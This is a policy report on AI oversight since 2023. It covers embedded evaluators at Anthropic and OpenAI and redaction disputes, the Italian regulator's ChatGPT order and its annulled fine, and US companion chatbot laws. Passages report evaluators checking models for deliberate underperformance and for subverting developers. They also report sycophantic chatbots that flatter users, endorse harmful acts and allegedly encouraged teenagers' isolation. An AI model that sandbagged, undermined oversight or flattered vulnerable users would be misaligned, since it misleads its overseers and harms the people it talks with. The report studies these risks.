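The promise of outside testing has changed more than any other since 2023. In the original text, companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming" and to "drawing on independent domain experts" for major releases. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* notes that most of the companies already had internal red teams, so the outside experts were the new part. The text did not specify who would choose the experts, how long they would have, or whether they could publish their findings, so a company could have kept its promise by hiring three biologists for a week.

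Governments then tried to become the outside testers. Around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting the American institute test their models directly. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar reviews in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

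Under these agreements, officials learn things that the public does not. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, in August 2026, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. Until the administration does, outsiders cannot check whether a company has met the framework's terms. Wang and colleagues found that the same problem was the main design flaw in the 2023 commitments.

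Private evaluators were meanwhile gaining more access to the models. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an automated review of the model's reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance, and had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

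The drafters of 2023 do not seem to have considered the limits of testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm inside the company months before release, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone does not cover. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, concluded that evaluators need to work inside the companies.

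In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The administration had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but with the accord it returned to the method he used in July 2023, securing voluntary commitments from companies.

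Six METR employees began work at Anthropic in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can redact non-public information |
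| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions, including of evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. What employees say in discussions needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

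Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there is no veto, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a right to redact. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside their models.

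OpenAI's pilot is weaker than what Altman had promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot may satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's own pledge, which OpenAI did not mention in its announcement. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027, so the shortfall may be temporary. Outsiders noticed it only because Altman had made the pledge in public and Transluce published the pilot's terms.

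### More access, less evidence

Redaction became a bigger problem as METR got closer to the most sensitive work. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risks were justified on balance. In the joint assessment of early 2026, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. The subject probably explains part of the change, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors.

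A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not supply the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and might speed up other developers. White repeated METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The elected committee therefore has to trust METR, much as the public previously had to trust Anthropic.

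How far METR deserves that trust is disputed. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR has been fairly modest about its role, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* denies that METR ever meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

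The objection about authority seems right. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR and damage only its reputation, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The objection about social ties is harder to act on, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know one another. Even the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 need only avoid financial interests in the developer, so friends of its staff could still qualify.

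Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Apollo's work at OpenAI will partly address this by testing four stated claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Apollo may find evidence against such a claim, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

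### How a promise becomes a law

When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed called them "a bridge to where we need to go" and expected them to help industry and government build the necessary skills. A promise can lead to a law in roughly three steps. First, companies establish a practice, such as writing a safety framework. Lawmakers then write the practice into law, because opponents can hardly call a duty impossible when several companies already fulfil it. Finally, companies already paying for the practice have little reason to fight the law, and may welcome it if it binds their rivals.

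Safety frameworks fit this account well. Developers promised them at Seoul in 2024, California made them a legal duty in 2025, and New York's legislators noted in the law itself that the major developers already published them. The account also fits what California left out. SB 53 omitted SB 1047's shutdown requirement and customer checks for computing clusters, neither of which had a counterpart in the White House commitments.

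The rival explanation is that companies promised what they already did or did not mind doing, and lawmakers then turned those promises into statutes. White House officials acknowledged in 2023 that some companies were already following some of the commitments. The first seven signatories later scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the audit, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. The frameworks also leave the most important decision to the developer, which sets its own danger thresholds under the state laws, as it did under its own promises.

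Outside audits help test the two accounts, because companies had promised outside testing but disliked a legal duty to undergo it. California and New York dropped the requirement, as the rival account predicts. Illinois adopted it in July 2026, two months before Amodei and Altman promised employee-like access, so its legislators were not copying that practice. Whistleblower protection does not fit either account neatly, since it appears in the California and Illinois laws but not among the eight commitments. The rules on theft of model weights do not fit neatly either, since New York and Illinois require large developers to describe their safeguards even though 11 of 16 companies had published nothing adequate about preventing such theft.

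Companies therefore seem to have influenced the form of the duties more than which subjects they cover. The easiest duty for companies to accept was publishing a document that the developer writes itself, and three states adopted it. The new laws also require the least change from the companies that already did the most, and many of the companies that scored low in the audit probably do not train models large enough to be covered.

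It is much harder to show that the promises of 2023 caused the practices. Nobody recorded what the 16 companies were doing in July 2023, so the audit measures their practices at the end of 2024 but not how much those practices had changed. Outside testing is the practice most likely to have resulted from the promises. Most of the companies had no public commitment to it before the White House asked, and government institutes, private evaluators and a state legislature have since built on the idea. But the break-in at Hugging Face and the speed of AI research were the more immediate reasons for letting evaluators into the offices, and both would have alarmed people even without the 2023 promises.

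## Enforcement records: existing law applied to chatbots

Data protection authorities could act against a chatbot under existing law. Italy's authority, the Garante, issued its order against ChatGPT almost four months before the White House commitments, relying on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. The Garante explained its reasoning in a series of decisions, so each of its demands can be traced from the first order to a court judgment three years later.

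### From the order to the return of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software error let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, e-mail addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. The error may have affected 440 people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed a fine. The breach was small, but it led the Garante to examine the whole service.

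The Garante's president signed the order alone on 30 March, under an emergency procedure, and the other members ratified it on 8 April. The order cited five articles of the GDPR, including those on children's consent and data protection by design (Garante Privacy, 2023). The Garante applied it to the data of everyone in Italy, partly because OpenAI had no way of telling which users were children. Ignoring such an order is a crime under Italian law, punishable by three months to two years in prison.

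OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The Garante would suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven.

| Demand | What OpenAI reported doing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how training uses personal data, including data on people who have never used ChatGPT | Published a new privacy policy, with links on the home, login and registration pages | The Garante counted this in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine |
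| Stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for training | Chose "legitimate interest" | The Garante left the suitability of this basis to Ireland's authority |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | Provided online forms | The forms remained after the service returned |
| Correct false statements about people, or erase the data if correction is impossible | Took requests, but was still researching how to correct a model | The Garante passed the question of accuracy to Ireland |
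| Add an age gate | Asked new users for a birth date, refused under-13s, and had older teenagers confirm a parent's consent | The Garante counted this in OpenAI's favour |
| Verify ages from 30 September 2023 | Chose an outside company, Yoti, on 29 September | OpenAI later denied that the law required this |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | Arranged an interview, newspaper notices, a web page and a video without prior agreement | The Garante imposed €5.68 million of the fine for this |

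OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. The Garante had demanded the new tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered its form for objections and erasure requests to users across Europe. The Italian order therefore also changed the service for people in countries that had issued no order.

A child could easily get past the age gate by typing a false birth date. For the stronger check, OpenAI suggested five methods, including credit cards and Italy's digital identity system, but the Garante left the choice to the company. Under the plan with Yoti, users could show an identity document or take a selfie. Software would estimate their age from the selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, which is enough to let a 12-year-old through.

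OpenAI argued in its defence that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification, and that it had accepted the Garante's demand voluntarily. The Garante disagreed, but it had obtained the change without having to establish that the law required it.

### What the fine punished

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned and sent OpenAI formal objections in January 2024. It adopted a €15 million fine that November and announced it on 20 December. The fine was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023, and the legal maximum was 4%, or roughly €38 million.

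Of the total, €9 million was for linked failures involving the legal basis, information for the public and age checks. Only €320,000 was for failing to report the March breach to the Garante. OpenAI had reported the breach to Ireland's authority within the 72-hour limit, but it did not yet have a company there when the breach happened. The rest, more than a third of the fine, was for the badly handled information campaign, which had nothing to do with how ChatGPT worked.

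In its English announcement, Garante Privacy (2024) stated that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without first identifying an appropriate legal basis". The finding was only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before the launch on 30 November 2022. The first draft of OpenAI's assessment dated from 24 February 2023. The Garante did not decide whether a company may rely on legitimate interest to train a model on data from the web.

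Legitimate interest is one of six legal bases for using personal data under the GDPR. It lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a lawful purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Most people whose data trained ChatGPT had never dealt with OpenAI, so it could hardly have asked them all for consent or relied on a contract with them. A ruling about missing paperwork affected only OpenAI's conduct at launch, but rejecting legitimate interest could have threatened the method used to build language models generally.

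The Garante also did not rule on accuracy. Chiara (2025) lists it among the violations behind the fine, but the Garante referred that issue to Ireland in its decision.

OpenAI also argued that the GDPR became relevant only once people in the EU had discovered and used ChatGPT. The Garante replied that a company offering a free, easy-to-use service worldwide intends to offer it to Europeans too, so OpenAI's duties began at launch. Accepting OpenAI's argument would have let a company release a product first and work out its legal position only if the product became popular.

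### How the fine fell

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main office. A company with no EU office answers to every national authority separately. OpenAI had no EU office when the Garante issued its order in March 2023. On 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante sent its objections, Ireland's authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment.

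The Garante tried to split the case by kind of violation. It kept the violations it considered complete by February 2024 and sent the rest to Ireland. Missing a 72-hour deadline is a completed violation, but if a chatbot keeps producing made-up facts about people, the violation may be continuing.

OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended it in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante should have transferred the entire pending case to Ireland, because the regulator had not reached a final decision when the Irish company gained recognition.

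Judge Colla found no legal basis for distinguishing completed from continuing violations. The Garante had relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which national authorities coordinate. According to that opinion, such changes of authority "mainly" concern continuing violations, and the judge pointed out that "mainly" does not mean "only". Under the Garante's approach, a court would also have to examine the violations before deciding which authority was competent to examine them.

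The ruling clarifies which regulator is in charge, but it lets a company under investigation change its regulator by opening an office elsewhere in the EU. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports criticism of the judgment by legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga. OpenAI told the court that it had founded its Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's order, so the dates do not support the idea that it created the company to escape the Italian case. The formal recognition 11 months later nevertheless saved OpenAI €15 million.

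The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The emergency order of 2023 was not part of the case either, so the judgment does not show that the Garante was wrong to issue it. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal in its timeline of the case, which ends with the judgment.

### Europe's common answer

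Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own investigations of ChatGPT in 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that by March 2026 none had led to a final decision on the launch period. Shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of one authority had said that its decision on OpenAI was ready.

The EDPB set up a ChatGPT task force in April 2023 to coordinate the investigations. Its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), published 13 months later, offered only "preliminary views" (William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*). On legitimate interest, the task force asked for a careful balance between the company's purpose and people's reasonable expectations, taking account of any safeguards (Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*). It did not decide whether OpenAI had struck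 that balance.

The task force was firmer on accuracy. Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024) quotes its conclusion that OpenAI's measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". Warning users that ChatGPT makes mistakes may stop them from believing a false statement, but it does not correct the statement. If the chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, a general warning does little to protect that person's reputation.

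Correcting the model is difficult because it has no editable file on each person. OpenAI told the Garante that it tries to correct an error through further training and, if that fails, filters the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* describes how OpenAI therefore steers people from correction towards erasure. Someone who only wants a wrong date of birth corrected may find that ChatGPT no longer provides any information about them, which could be worse than the original mistake for a politician or a small business owner.

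Ireland's authority then asked the EDPB for a common position on AI models, and the board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024, three days before the Garante announced its fine. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) lists the opinion's three main questions: when a model counts as anonymous, whether legitimate interest can justify developing or using it, and what happens if a developer trained it on unlawfully processed data.

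Authorities have to judge separately whether each model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted that legitimate interest can be a valid basis for using personal data, but each company must show that its own use passes the usual three-part test, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

The consequences of unlawful training depend on whether the finished model still contains personal data. Suppose a company unlawfully trains a model on posts from a patients' forum. If someone could extract those posts from the model, the original violation may also make later use of the model unlawful. According to a presentation by the EDPB (2025), if the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later operation. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models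 are anonymous, and authorities have to check those claims, which is difficult.

Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues report in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies welcomed the EDPB's confirmation on legitimate interest but had hoped for more practical solutions. The opinion gave authorities a common method but did not settle whether any particular model was lawful. In the same presentation, the EDPB announced work on guidelines for web scraping and a task force on enforcing the rules for generative AI.

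Ireland's authority also got results without imposing fines. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently. Like Italy's order, both actions threatened something each company needed soon, which probably gave the authority more influence than the prospect of a fine years later would have.

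### Replika and DeepSeek

Eight weeks before its order against ChatGPT, the Garante had issued one against Replika, a chatbot app from the American company Luka that offers users an artificial friend or partner. In January 2025 it acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

| | Replika | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 2 February 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 30 January 2025 |
| Main concerns | Legal basis, information for users, risks to children | Legal basis, information, risks to children, accuracy | Legal basis, information, storage of data in China |
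| Company's response | Negotiated, and the Garante suspended the order on conditions in June 2023 | Negotiated and made changes within a month | Said it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply |
| Result | Fine of €5 million in 2025 | Fine of €15 million, annulled in 2026 | Order still in force in March 2026 |

All three cases concern legal basis and information for users, and two concern risks to children. The GDPR and the Garante's own habits explain these similarities better than any precedent set by the ChatGPT order. All three orders apply the GDPR, and the Replika order came before the ChatGPT order. The Garante's practice with chatbots is a clear case of conversion, since it had demanded age checks before chatbots were an issue. In January 2021 it ordered TikTok to stop processing the data of users whose age the company could not establish.

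The length of each restriction depended heavily on whether the company cooperated. OpenAI negotiated and resumed service within a month, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it and was still under the order more than a year later. The Rome judgment does not help a company in DeepSeek's position, because every national authority can act against a company as long as it has no establishment in the EU.

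### The American inquiry

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2023, *The Washington Post* published a 20-page demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The commission was investigating whether the company had mishandled personal data or harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. It asked about the March breach and about complaints that ChatGPT had made false statements about real people.

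American and Italian officials shared some concerns but had different powers. The Garante could restrict the service at once and negotiate afterwards, whereas the FTC normally has to bring a case or reach a settlement before it can make a company change its product.

Two years later, the FTC had announced neither charges nor a settlement. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan recommended reviewing investigations that the commission had begun under the previous administration, in case they placed too heavy a burden on AI innovation. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the public cannot tell whether it found nothing, lost interest or kept working. The inquiry has produced no public ruling for other regulators to follow. In September 2025 the FTC opened a separate inquiry into companion chatbots and children.

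### What the Italian ban cost

Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT gave economists a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that affects one group but not a similar one. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studies more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares the hourly output of users in Italy with that of users in other European countries, before and after the ban.

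This method is called difference-in-differences. If Italian programmers' average output fell from 10 units to 7 while output elsewhere fell from 10 to 9, the method would attribute 2 units of the Italian fall to the ban and the other 1 to something that affected everyone, such as a holiday. It assumes that, without the ban, output in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Data on Google searches and on the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also showed increased use of tools to get round the block. The average across all Italian users may therefore understate the effect on those who lost access, because it includes programmers who were still using ChatGPT.

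In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used a larger sample of more than 36,000 users and found that the ban's effects varied with experience. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have improved because they were no longer losing time on faulty suggestions from ChatGPT. These results make it hard to defend the simple claim that the ban halved Italian programmers' output.

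Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed ones. This figure reflects investors' fears as well as companies' actual losses, because investors did not know at first that the ban would last only a month.

These studies measure the economic harm from a ban but not its influence on later law, so they cannot show whether other governments avoided bans because of that harm. They also omit benefits such as better privacy notices and fewer children using the service, which do not appear in GitHub data or share prices.

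### Why no wave of bans followed

Other European authorities had much less reason to impose a ban once OpenAI had changed ChatGPT. OpenAI's new privacy policy and forms already covered their citizens, and the task force let them pursue the remaining questions together. From February 2024, the one-stop shop also moved most of the responsibility to Ireland. Several authorities sent their files there, as the Tribunale di Roma noted in support of its decision.

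Cross-Border Data Forum asks whether Europe's data protection authorities also feared harming innovation. That may have contributed, but the transfer to Ireland is enough to explain many of the stalled cases. It explains less about the ten months before the transfer, when each authority could still have acted alone. Those authorities had seen Italy get most of what it wanted within a month, so a second ban would have achieved little.

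Cross-Border Data Forum credits the Italian ban with a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age-verification system within weeks. It overstates the change on age, because OpenAI only added a question about users' birth dates in April 2023. The notice and the opt-out are better evidence of lasting influence. At a 2024 hearing, OpenAI told the Garante that the measures it had introduced after the order had become part of the company's structure. They outlasted the ban and did not depend on the fine.

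However, the survival of these tools is weak evidence of path dependence. The GDPR already gave people rights to information and to object, so OpenAI would probably have had to offer similar tools in Europe even if Italy had never acted. The order most likely made OpenAI offer them sooner. It had less effect on the two hardest questions, accuracy and the legal basis for training data, because OpenAI could return to Italy without a final answer to either. The Garante no longer had the case by the time an answer might have come.

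To restrict ChatGPT again, the Garante would now need an exception to the one-stop shop. The GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent measures to protect people in its own country, but only for up to three months.

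## New statutes on companion chatbots and AI-generated content

Apart from Italy's orders, the measures of 2023 contained little about how a chatbot might affect the person talking to it. American states have since passed a series of laws on companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing personal conversation, as they might with a friend or partner. Other laws require companies or users to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, or that a machine made a picture, recording or text. Governments were working on disclosure before ChatGPT and promoted it in 2023, so it is a useful comparison for the newer companion chatbot laws.

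### Teenagers, lawsuits and a federal inquiry

Roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, and 11% use them daily, according to figures from Minnesota's attorney general cited in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Some apps, such as Character.AI, offer invented characters. General products like ChatGPT can also serve as companions because they can recall earlier chats and use emotional language.

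Many users value a companion that is always available and does not judge them. The committee worries most about sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on their ratings learn to agree. The committee cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. The study also found that users came to trust sycophantic models more, so a company that fixed the problem might lose customers.

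Several families have blamed chatbots for a child's death. Juliana Peralta, 13, died by suicide in Colorado in November 2023 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. Adam Raine, 16, died in California in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Their families' lawsuits allege that the chatbots encouraged the children's isolation or discouraged them from seeking help. Character.AI and Google settled several such cases in early 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

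In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from user engagement. It used its power to conduct studies that "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose", whereas its 2023 inquiry into OpenAI had looked for violations of the law. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the new study, and Chairman Andrew Ferguson called protecting children online a top priority of the Trump administration's FTC.

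Companies were already changing their products. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, and OpenAI promised to let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive a warning if ChatGPT detected acute distress.

### The first two state laws

New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots, through its 2025 budget. Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails* describes two main duties. Operators must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human, and they must refer anyone who expresses thoughts of suicide to a crisis service.

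The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) followed in October and covers any AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. They may not offer a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

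The rules for minors applied only to users an operator "knows" are minors, so an operator that never learned a user's age had no such duties towards that user. Legislators had also weakened the bill by removing two provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes an earlier version that required regular independent audits, and another California Legislature analysis lists a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive use.

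Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter companion chatbot bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He promised to work on a new bill the next year. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. They dropped the measure after other advocates objected to bypassing the legislature, but its framework became the starting point for the 2026 bill.

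### How the laws spread and grew

LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve states had some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. All the companion laws counted in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) include crisis protocols and reminders. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. Tennessee's narrower law bans AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

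The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares the laws of California, Oregon and Washington and finds a shift from requiring disclosure towards regulating the chatbot's design. The table also includes New York's laws and a second California law.

| Law | Notices | Crisis protocol | Rules for minors | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Every three hours | Referral to a crisis service | None specific to minors | Attorney general |
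| California SB 243, 2025 | If users might be misled; every three hours for minors | Referral, and no content promoting self-harm | No sexual images | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225, from 2027 | Every three hours; hourly for minors | Also covers eating disorders | No romance, excessive praise or encouragement to withdraw from family | Users, without a fixed minimum |
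| Oregon SB 1546, from 2027 | If users might be misled; every three hours for minors | Further intervention if distress continues | No simulated emotional dependence or rewards that prolong use | Users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Periodic reminders for minors | Alert to a parent or direct access to a helpline | Time limits, no romance and no disproportionate flattery | Public prosecutors and harmed children |
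| New York, from 2027 | Leaves the 2025 notices in force | No content promoting self-harm | Twelve banned features | Attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported the bill. From July 2027, default settings will limit a child's chatbot use to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications and, with narrow exceptions, turn off memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

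*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators must alert parents to a threat of self-harm. But in an imminent crisis, the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to notify a linked parent, if that is safe, or to connect the child directly to a helpline. Operators have a general duty to notify a parent, where practicable, only once they know that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

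Adam's Law also borrows the structure of the frontier laws. Operators must assess risks before releasing a chatbot, publish a safety policy and hire outside auditors, though the first audits are not due until 2029. Companies with revenue below $500 million, the same figure SB 53 uses to define a large frontier developer, are exempt until 2032. Legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 243 a year earlier, so this is another duty that was dropped and later revived.

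The new law deletes SB 243's rules for minors, apparently from January 2027, but most of their replacements don't start until July. Unless another law requires them, three-hour reminders for minors will not be mandatory in California during those six months. The new law will also let families sue over many more kinds of harmful output, but they will have to prove actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

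New York's second law, the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), restricts conversations more directly. A chatbot may not tell a minor that it has feelings, claim a personal relationship or present an opinion as its own. It also may not use information about the user's health or personal life from an earlier session. If a 15-year-old mentions exam nerves on Monday, the chatbot may not use that on Tuesday, even to offer help.

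The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", apart from customer service and similar tools, so it probably covers most general chatbots. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). If a pupil shares a short story and the chatbot replies "I prefer your second ending", that could be a banned opinion.

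An operator must apply these restrictions unless it has checked that the user is an adult. It can accept a user's word that they are a child, but needs more than that to treat them as an adult. A child could have passed ChatGPT's age gate in Italy in 2023 by entering a false birth date, but that will not be enough in New York.

### Congress, Britain and Australia

The Future of Privacy Forum lists three federal proposals: the SAFE Bots Act, the CHAT Act and the GUARD Act. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, comes from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing advanced models in 2023. In late October, ABC News still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI". Bills that have not passed will lapse in January.

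Britain and Australia have regulated chatbots through online safety laws that were not specifically about AI. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web, but does not fully cover private conversations with a chatbot. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes in September 2025 that require companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. The codes took effect in March 2026.

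### Article 50 and the older duty to disclose

Rules on disclosing the use of bots and AI-generated content are older than ChatGPT. California passed a law in 2018 against using undisclosed bots to mislead people in sales and elections, and China's labelling rules date from 2022. The European Commission proposed in 2021 requiring companies to tell people when they were talking to a machine and to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. In 2023, governments added a stronger demand that developers mark the output itself. Companies promised the White House that they would mark AI-generated sound and images, and EU negotiators added a marking requirement to the AI Act.

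That duty is now in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin. An organisation that publishes a deepfake must disclose it, though the rules are lighter for art and satire. Published AI text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

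Generative systems already on the market in August got a few extra months to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content. The law requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but does not specify a method. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet this requirement. Under its first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine several techniques, because no single one is reliable enough.

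### What lawmakers expected of watermarks

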